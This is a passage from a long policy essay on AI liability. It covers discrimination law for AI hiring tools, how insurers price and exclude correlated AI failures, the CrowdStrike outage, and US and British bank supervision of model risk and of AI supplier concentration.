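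Colorado's broader 2024 law would have required both developers and users of AI in important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care against discrimination. It would have covered vendors whether or not they counted as employers' agents. The legislature twice delayed the law and amended it. The version due to take effect on January 1, 2027, includes the disclosure and correction duties that Colorado banks will face when they refuse a loan. Similar rights would help a job applicant whose file contains the wrong dates, but would do little for one whose file is accurate. The original law might not have helped that second applicant either, because it defined discrimination by protected groups.

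Connecticut made a narrower change. Since October 1, employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Lin's reasoning about agents suggests that this defence was never strong.

### Correcting a shared tool once

Defenders of shared tools reasonably reply that a hundred personnel departments may each have different prejudices, and that no auditor could find them all. With one vendor, an auditor can test one system, and a correction reaches every customer. The pymetrics study itself supports this, because the researchers could examine 156 employers from one set of records and rerun old applicants through hundreds of models, which nobody can do with human recruiters. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a single court order could change more hiring than decades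 of separate lawsuits.

The reply holds only if the auditor looks for the right thing. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its staff had reported no worrying differences overall in a published analysis. The outside researchers found such differences when they split the same kind of data by job. An auditor who uses the wrong test gives every customer the same false reassurance.

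It also assumes there is one thing to correct. Workday says its customers' tools differ too much for a joint trial, and if so, one repair won't fix them all either. Pymetrics had hundreds of models, and only 42 of them served more than one employer. This variety makes auditing more expensive, but it also gives applicants rejected by one model a chance with another.

Repeated rejection without group bias is harder to correct because each individual decision may be correct. A vendor that adjusts its model to favour cautious players will move someone else to the bottom. Creel and Hellman suggested adding some randomness instead. If a tool passed borderline applicants half the time, at random and separately for each employer, only about one in 1,000 of them would fail at all ten. The employers would lose little, since a score just below the line is almost no help in predicting who will do the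 job better. They would have to accept that two identical applicants can get different results, as they could when each employer made its own decisions.

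## Insurers that exclude AI losses

When one tool fails at hundreds of companies at once, whoever is responsible may be unable to pay everyone it harms. Liability law mostly relies on insurance to solve this problem. A small builder who burns down a $2 million house usually needs an insurer to pay for it, because few small builders have $2 million.

Insurance can also prevent accidents, because an insurer that pays for them has reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and turn the worst away. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, American fire insurers founded a standards body in 1896 whose model codes still shape building law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that a firm can ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for, but a premium that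 reflects the risk makes it pay for that harm a little every year.

Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, meaning that a firm takes less care because someone else will pay. Which effect is stronger varies. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds, some small producers with poor environmental records left the business and environmental outcomes improved. By contrast, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and done little to improve their customers' security.

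### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Suppose a vendor's AI model runs in 10,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. On average, 100 deployments fail each year and cause $100 million of harm. That average is the same whether they fail independently or all at once, but almost everything else differs:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
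| Average harm per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| A typical year | 100 failures, give or take 10 | No failures |
| A very bad year | About 130 failures, or $130 million | 10,000 failures, or $10 billion |
| Average payment by a vendor with $2 billion | $100 million | $20 million |

If everything fails together, the vendor has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion but can pay only $2 billion. Its expected payment is $20 million, a fifth of the $100 million expected harm. It would therefore save money by refusing a $30 million precaution that removed the risk entirely, which is the problem Shavell described.

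Real failures fall between these extremes. If *n* deployments each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread. When *r* is zero, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10 failures. When *r* is only 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 101, so the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100 failures, ten times as large.

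Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by selling more policies, but this barely helps when AI failures are correlated. If failures are independent, going from 10,000 policies to a million cuts the spread in the average loss per policy from about $1,000 to about $100. If the correlation between failures is 0.01, the spread stays near $10,000, as large as the expected loss per policy.

The same correlation can also produce very different bad years. A correlation of about 0.01 could mean that half of all years have no failures and the other half have about 200, which an insurer could plan for. It could also mean that almost every year has about 100 failures, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that everything fails. Ten years of claims would probably reveal the first pattern but almost certainly miss the second.

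Even if everyone knew the odds, a shared failure would be expensive to insure because the insurer must hold enough money to cover it. Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year on that money, and the average loss per deployment is $10,000 whether failures are independent or shared. For independent failures, a reserve of $50 million on top of the premiums is ample. It costs $2.5 million a year, so the insurer can charge about $10,250 per deployment. For a shared failure, the reserve has to be more than $9 billion, and the price rises to almost $60,000.

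### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use to build their policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional ISO forms, available since January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which pays when, for example, a company's product injures a customer. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

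The exclusions are AI-specific rules in private contracts, but the underlying liability law is still technology-neutral. A shop that gives a customer dangerous instructions for installing a heater can be liable whether an employee or a chatbot wrote them. An insurance policy with the broadest exclusion would cover only the employee's mistake.

The forms also need a definition of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes systems that create text, images or code from those that process data and make decisions. Some systems are hard to classify this way, such as a language model that reads a maintenance report and answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

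The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely alleges AI use. Plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so some may leave AI out of the complaint.

The number of businesses that have lost cover is unclear. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. But approval allows insurers to use an exclusion without requiring them to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion "records" in force in August. By September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes,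 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), still a small number compared with the millions of American businesses that have liability insurance.

Erin Kenneally, whose company helps insurers price AI risk, thinks that most businesses have not bought an AI policy and that many have lost cover without noticing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). In Britain, some insurers are instead adding wording that expressly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

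### Insurers' reasons and the claims so far

AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

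Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market in London found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they wrote policies and that respondents mostly relied on opinion.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon gave the reason closest to the arithmetic above when he said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and reached a similar view. It found that insurers already offer cover for some AI failures, such as a model whose accuracy declines, and concluded that dependence on a few general-purpose models was the clearest new problem. The comparison used insurers' public statements, which may differ from what the insurers would pay.

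The figures on claims support the simpler reasons better than Kalinich's:

- American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years, according to data from the AI insurer Testudo. The first figure starts from a very low base.
- Patent and copyright claims each made up more than a tenth of the cases.
- In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses, according to Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*
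- Known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Insurers have good reason to be nervous about a risk that varies this much. But none of these figures shows a fault in one model injuring the customers of thousands of companies at once, so that loss is still a forecast.

Many AI losses may still fall under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call *silent* cover. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. AIUC sells AI insurance, and some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

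A company with silent cover can still have a claim refused. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. Those suits blamed the design of Meta's products, much as the chatbot suits do, so insurers may also argue that they have no duty to defend AI companies, even under policies without an AI exclusion.

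### Companies that sell AI cover

Some insurers do sell policies for AI, usually with conditions that let them check the risk. CSIS and aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, describe several:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised | Both sides agree on a measure of performance first |
| Armilla | False outputs, poor performance and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
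| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with certification and quarterly tests |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data and some legal violations | Only for companies' own generative models |
| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | The customer must show that it follows the Act's governance rules |

AXA XL's condition leaves out businesses that only use ChatGPT or a similar service, which are the least able to inspect the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, apart from certain intellectual property claims. Under those terms, a clinic that spends $20,000 a year and faces a $1 million injury claim could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The injured patient may still be able to sue OpenAI directly.

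AI developers also have limited insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, and Anthropic paid its copyright settlement from its own funds.

An often-cited chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, makes the gap look larger than it is. The chart compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one policy that covers a given loss, and companies don't expect cyber insurance to cover bodily injury. When the association published the chart in October 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect, ordinary liability policies could still cover bodily injury and property damage from defective AI.

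Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to fill the remaining gaps. They predict that worries about insuring AI will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary claims, such as a chatbot's bad advice to one customer. It is less persuasive for a fault in a widely used model, because selling more policies doesn't spread that risk. Cyber insurance also took about 20 years to mature.

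*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the GovAI report that AIUC led, is more cautious. It argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and catastrophe modeling.

### Ways to make sure someone can pay

Governments could require insurance, as they do for drivers. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends this for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some harms. Trout, who works for AIUC, would require insurance only from the few most advanced developers and only for named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover. He would not let them use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the parent would still bear the loss. Trout expects a broader requirement with lower limits to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if the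 law allowed it.

The practical objection is that insurers might not offer the required policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few hundred million dollars of cover might be available, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but doubts that the market would offer much more than $500 million. To get more cover, governments would have to either push developers to form a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurers to share the risk. In the earlier example, even adding $2 billion of cover to the vendor's own $2 billion would only raise the expected payment from $20 million to $40 million, well below the $100 million of expected harm.

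Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* against the strict liability that often accompanies such proposals, because it could leave potential victims worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem for the largest AI companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion bill, about the most that any company can insure against, from their own resources. Many startups couldn't. In mid-2025 it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, but they have since raised far more money. Trout thinks a stronger reason for compulsory insurance is that competition leads developers to neglect the risk of rare disasters. But a shared failure can also start at a vendor with far less money, such as Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

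The law could instead require firms to hold reserves. This avoids moral hazard because a firm's own money stays at risk, and it doesn't require an insurer to price a policy. But it is wasteful, since a vendor would have to set aside $10 billion to cover an average harm of $100 million a year. Few firms could set aside that much, and without an insurer, nobody outside the firm would have a financial reason to inspect it.

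Governments have also shared risks that private insurers wouldn't take on alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer. The act caps their liability at the total of the two layers, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate anyone still unpaid. AIUC's report outlines a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. This would cover a $10 billion failure without taxpayer money. But AIUC also estimates, as PYMNTS notes, that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, which is several times the size of the fund.

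CSIS favours preparing a government layer above such a fund, though it wants loss data first. (Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers of AI systems, another of the report's proposals, funded the report.) One objection is that developers may take less care if they expect a rescue. It is also hard to define the event that would trigger payment. America's nuclear reactors are at known sites, but companies have built general-purpose models into a great many products. Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a 2017 cyberattack counted as an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

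The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a different approach in 2024. Courts can't collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so they could award punitive damages in smaller cases that nearly became catastrophes. In the earlier example, the vendor escapes an average of $80 million a year in liability. If it has a near miss every two years, punitive damages of $160 million each time would make up the difference.

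This would give even an uninsurable firm a reason to take care, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. An award of $160 million over a $1 million injury would far exceed that ratio. The threat would also encourage companies to hide near misses that insurers need them to report.

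Another new ISO form excludes punitive damages from liability policies (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The exclusion might help Weil's approach, since the developer would have to pay those damages itself.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software can also fail on many computers at once. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

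Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Parametrix, a cyber insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Delta said it had lost $500 million, but CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Customers of AI developers could also face large losses that neither their insurers nor the developer would fully cover.

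CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. That may be true of a break-in, but CrowdStrike's customers had correlated losses because they all received the same bad update from a shared supplier. A generative AI exclusion would not have protected an insurer from those losses.

AI could still make the problem worse. A model could give slightly wrong medical advice for months before anyone notices, whereas crashed computers are obvious within minutes. Switching suppliers may also help less, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. But a flawed model may fail only on certain questions, so its customers wouldn't all suffer losses at once, unlike CrowdStrike's.

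A rule on correlated failure should therefore cover any widely shared software, whether or not it counts as AI. For example, regulators could require a supplier to send each update to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Unlike insurance, this reduces the correlation. It works best for faults that show up quickly, so an AI developer might also have to keep some customers on the old version for months.

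## Bank supervisors and their rules on models

A supplier's faulty update can hurt a bank as much as any other customer, but a bank also has supervisors who can ask beforehand whether it understands the software it relies on. American supervisors were asking this about models long before companies began selling language models. For 15 years they relied on one technology-neutral document, which they replaced in April 2026 with guidance that excludes the newest kinds of AI.

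### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The old document, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), deals with *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call it SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Its definition of a model is broad. Any quantitative method counts if it applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn data into estimates. A spreadsheet formula can qualify as easily as a neural network, and so can a method that starts from experts' opinions, provided that a number comes out at the end. The guidance has three main demands:

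1. **Sound design.** The bank should have documents and evidence that support the method and the variables chosen, in line with published research and good industry practice.
2. **Independent validation.** People who neither built the model nor use it, and who don't care whether it passes, should generally do the checking. The bank should review each model at least once a year, and a model bought from a vendor needs the same checks as one built in-house.
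3. **Comparison with results.** The bank should compare the model's forecasts with what happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build it.

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders used a new model to estimate how much they could lose in a day. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 20% instead of 40%. The bank's task force concluded in January 2013 that the error had probably halved the measured volatility. This made the traders' positions look safer than they were, though it didn't cause their losses of about $6 billion. A reviewer who recalculated one line by hand could have caught the error.

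### Why a vendor's language model is hard to validate

Suppose a bank rents a general-purpose language model and has it read small firms' accounts and letters, then estimate each firm's chance of defaulting within a year. The output is a number, so the 2011 definition covers it. If the bank asked for a written opinion instead, the definition arguably wouldn't apply, even if the opinion swayed the loan officer just as much. (A footnote in the guidance asked for rigorous controls on such qualitative methods too.)

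The first obstacle is showing that the model's design is sound. A statistician who builds an ordinary default model picks perhaps a dozen variables and can defend each of them, but nobody picked the language model's variables, and the vendor keeps its training data secret. The longer attachment to the 2011 guidance allowed for secretive vendors by letting banks rely more on testing a model from the outside, such as by changing one input and checking how the estimate changes. That works for a model with twelve inputs, but when the input is a letter, the estimate may also change because the applicant wrote "we expect to recover" instead of "we will recover", and no tester can try every wording.

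A bank can easily make validation independent, since its validators didn't build the model, but they have little to inspect. If they run the model twice on the same file, they may get two different estimates. They could compare it with another company's model, but leading models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

When a vendor regularly replaces its model, a bank may never have a full year of results for the version it is using. Suppose each version is available for 12 months and the bank's validators need three months to approve it, which leaves nine months of use. The first loans scored with that version have a full year of results in month 15, three months after the version is withdrawn. The bank can still learn how good the old version was, and missed payments give it some early signs before the full year is up.

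A bank could instead test the new version of the model on old loans whose outcomes it already knows. But because the training data is secret, the bank can't check whether the data includes reports of some of those firms' bankruptcies. If it does, a high estimate of default risk for a failed company would reflect those reports rather than an ability to predict default. Loans made after the training data ends would avoid this problem, but they may be too recent to have outcomes. The problem is worse for well-known companies than for corner shops, which rarely make the news.

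Rapid change in vendor software weakens the 2011 approach more than secrecy alone does. The formula for the FICO credit score is also secret, but American mortgage lenders used the same few versions of the score for about two decades, so they had plenty of time to compare the scores with results.

Still, the guidance covered models that a bank can't fully test. The bank could give the model's estimate less weight, use the model only alongside others, or restrict it to small loans. A strict reader would conclude that the framework hadn't failed, and that it called for caution with language models because banks lack the evidence to justify using them more freely.

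### The exclusion of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. Several changes have nothing to do with AI:

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
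| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, and not simple arithmetic or most rule-based software |
| Who validates it | Generally people with no part in building or using it | Anyone able to do it rigorously, whatever the bank's internal structure |
| How often | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

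The guidance mentions generative and agentic AI in only one footnote, which describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Its principles still apply to other AI, such as a neural network that only predicts defaults.

This distinction is odd in practice. A bank could use both a conventional neural network and a language model to estimate the same borrower's chance of default, and the guidance would cover only the conventional network, even though the language model is harder to check. AI-specific rules usually add duties, but here the agencies excluded language models from a technology-neutral rule.

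That could tempt a bank to use a language model to avoid the paperwork. The temptation is probably small, because the agencies also said they would not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance on any model, which left less paperwork to avoid.

Banks still face constraints on their use of generative AI. The same footnote says that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine what controls it puts on tools outside the guidance. Under another footnote, supervisors can still act against legal violations and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Other technology-neutral rules also remained in force, including the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan and the limits on automated trading.

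By early summer, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they could control increasingly autonomous models.

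This left banks facing examinations without knowing what examiners expected. Senator Mark Warner complained about it in a June letter to the Treasury Secretary. Many banks get AI through their software suppliers, Warner (2026) wrote, and face examiners "without clearly defined supervisory expectations". He wanted the agencies to explain how their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers applies to AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies had promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI.

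### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, when it issued a framework for its own examiners as Bulletin 2026-54. *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from an executive order. According to a footnote, the phrase refers to artificial intelligence as federal law already defined it, together with its promise and advancing capabilities. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human reviewed it.

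The framework covers only AI, and the OCC considers it most relevant to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Yet under it, examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can increase a bank's credit, compliance or operational risks, and the bank should manage it as part of those risks. That seems right, because a bad loan loses the bank the same amount whether a person or an AI system approved it. Staff in a separate AI department might also know little about lending, even if they understand models well.

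The OCC suggests deciding which uses need the most care by looking at the potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, more than at technical sophistication. For example, the agency says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions "could present greater risk than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting assistance".

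For example, suppose the simple agent sends 10,000 payments a day, averaging $5,000 each, and misdirects one in 1,000. That is ten payments, or $50,000, every day. Suppose also that an advanced language model at the same bank drafts 1,000 memos a day and makes a mistake in 5% of them. Its error rate is 50 times higher, but an employee reads each memo before anyone uses it and catches most of the 50 mistakes.

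If someone had to approve every payment, the bank would lose most of its reason for having the agent. At a minute each, 10,000 approvals take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. The OCC's framework also describes a weaker kind of oversight, in which people watch the system and can step in. High volume therefore pushes banks toward weaker oversight in the same cases where errors multiply.

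A sensible compromise would be to require an employee's approval only for large payments. If the 200 largest make up $30 million of the day's $50 million, one employee could check 60% of the money in under three and a half hours.

The simple rules-based agent in the example produces payments rather than estimates, so it probably was not a model under the 2011 definition. The April guidance also excludes it, and many engineers wouldn't call it AI. It is dangerous because it can move money without anyone's approval, as could Power Peg, the outdated trading function that nearly destroyed Knight Capital. Although the OCC doesn't draw this implication, a property-based rule for any software with that power would cover all of these programs, and examiners would not have to decide whether any of them was "super intelligence".

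#### Updates and shared models

The framework is vaguer about the problems that make a language model hard to validate. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change. It may also adapt how often and how independently it tests the system, depending on how quickly the model changes, how variable its answers are and whether the vendor updates it continuously. But "adapt" could mean testing a fast-changing model more often, or giving up on a full validation because the next version will arrive before the validation is finished. The bank also has to know that the model has changed, which may depend on the vendor telling it.

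The OCC's AI framework is also weaker on correlated failure than the April guidance. In that guidance, the agencies recommended that banks consider the combined risk of their ordinary models, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". The OCC says its AI framework implies no requirement to add up AI risk. A bank might use one language model to screen payments for fraud, answer customers and summarise loan files, and a bad update could damage all three at once. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's internal reports may cover concentrations of AI risk. A careful bank would therefore catch this problem, but an examiner has little basis for insisting that a bank look for it.

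The framework is not binding, and it mostly describes things a bank "may" or "could" do. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, points out that banks typically follow such guidance closely anyway. A bank that ignores the framework will still be examined the next year by someone who has read it.

The April guidance also does not apply to every bank. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September their umbrella group published its own guide for examiners, with questions, lists of documents to request and tiers of risk. Most state-supervised banks are far below the $30 billion mark, so the guide may reach many banks that the April guidance was never really meant for.

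### The case for waiting and its critics

In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) relays supervisors' argument that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. This is a reasonable case for leaving generative AI out at first. Guidance written in 2024 might have assumed that an employee would read a chatbot's answers, and would have been little help to a bank whose AI agent makes payments. A bad standard can also do harm, because banks spend money meeting it and examiners stop looking beyond it.

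Some bankers thought the old standard, SR 11-7, was already doing harm, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models but had slowed careful projects when applied rigidly to language models. The piece supports removing a framework that doesn't fit, but expresses concern about removing it "without replacing it".

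It also notes that calling a document guidance does not settle whether it is a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule that agencies should have submitted to Congress, and banks had treated it like one.

In its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets called for an end to the exclusion of generative AI from the agencies' model risk framework. It argued that the agencies had kept the framework for familiar models with modest risks while exempting the systems that nobody understands well. It wanted supervisors to adapt their expectations to generative AI instead of waiving them. It added that SR 11-7 had listed novelty, rapid evolution and complexity as qualities that raise model risk. This overstates the 2011 letter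 a little, since the letter lists complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, wide use and large potential impact, but doesn't mention novelty. The argument still holds, because a new and changing system will usually have uncertain assumptions.

I find the argument for waiting persuasive for detailed requirements and weak for general ones.

The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years because it called for evidence from banks without specifying a method, and a request to test a system before relying on it still applies when the system improves. The OCC's behaviour supports this. Less than seven months after the agencies declared the technology too new for their guidance, the OCC issued a framework for it and promised to keep updating the framework.

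Other critics wanted more supervision generally. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies may matter more than the wording of any guidance, since an examiner who finds a badly controlled agent has to be able to act. But Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

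In September, 26 attorneys general warned Congress that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted their letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The contrast is fair, but the two groups addressed different companies. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the coalition wanted federal oversight of safety testing and public findings after incidents, which would mainly affect AI developers. Those measures could still help banks, because a validator who can't inspect a vendor's model would at least have test results from someone other than the vendor.

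### Britain's reliance on existing rules

British regulators have mostly kept AI inside their existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles to larger banks since May 2024. The principles resemble SR 11-7, but their definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs. A language model that writes an opinion of a borrower can therefore count as a model, whereas the American definition required a numerical output. The wider definition makes it clearer that British banks have to validate such systems, but their validators face the same problems as American ones, because the training data is secret and model versions disappear.

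The FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers, has also said it doesn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on firms' duties, such as acting to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose MPs made the criticism in January 2026, asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much senior managers must understand about the systems they answer for. It also wanted stress tests built around an AI failure. It did not ask for a new AI law for banks. The Bank of England replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks. Its plans to test for herding and its deputy governor's doubts about technology-neutral rules came later.

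Warner and the committee made much the same complaint about opposite policies. America had taken generative AI out of its model guidance and Britain had left it in, but firms in both countries could not tell what a supervisor would accept. A neutral rule can cover a new technology and still leave people unsure what it requires, which is the loss of certainty that Koops warned about. The usual remedy is worked examples. An example of an acceptable way to validate a model that changes every few months would probably help banks more than another statement that the existing rules apply.

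### Many banks and a few AI suppliers

Model risk guidance applies to each bank separately. A bank can list its own models, but if forty competitors rent the same one, only a supervisor is in a position to notice.

The European Central Bank warned in 2024 that widespread use of a few AI suppliers could encourage herding and create suppliers that are too big to fail. In a survey published that November, the Bank of England and the FCA found that outside suppliers provided a third of financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers made up 73% of those named. According to Better Markets, the Federal Reserve raised the problem of a "monoculture of models" in congressional working-group sessions.

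The concern became more urgent in 2026. Anand and colleagues reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared AI could disrupt markets sooner than expected. Much of the fear was about cyberattacks. In October, CrowdStrike said someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Rules about a bank's own models can't stop an attacker's model, so the bank's ability to recover matters more.

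A bank's recovery plan can look sound to an examiner who reads it alone and still fail because too many other banks rely on the same backup. Suppose 60 banks use language models, 44 from one developer and 16 from another, and each bank names the other developer as its backup. The smaller developer has spare capacity for only eight more banks, half the number it already serves. If the larger developer fails, 44 banks will try to switch and 36 of them won't be able to.

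A supervisor could look for such collisions by comparing the plans, or supervise the suppliers directly. Britain has had a regime for *critical third parties* since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set resilience standards for it and require tests. The Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. The EU has a similar system and named its first 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

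Both regimes are property-based, because they apply when the financial system depends on a supplier, whatever that supplier sells. They could therefore cover an AI developer without defining AI. But they are better suited to outages than to errors that don't interrupt service. A developer could keep its service running all year while an update made its model slightly more likely to accept fraudulent invoices at dozens of banks. To catch that, someone would have to compare the banks' errors as well as their recovery plans.

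## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

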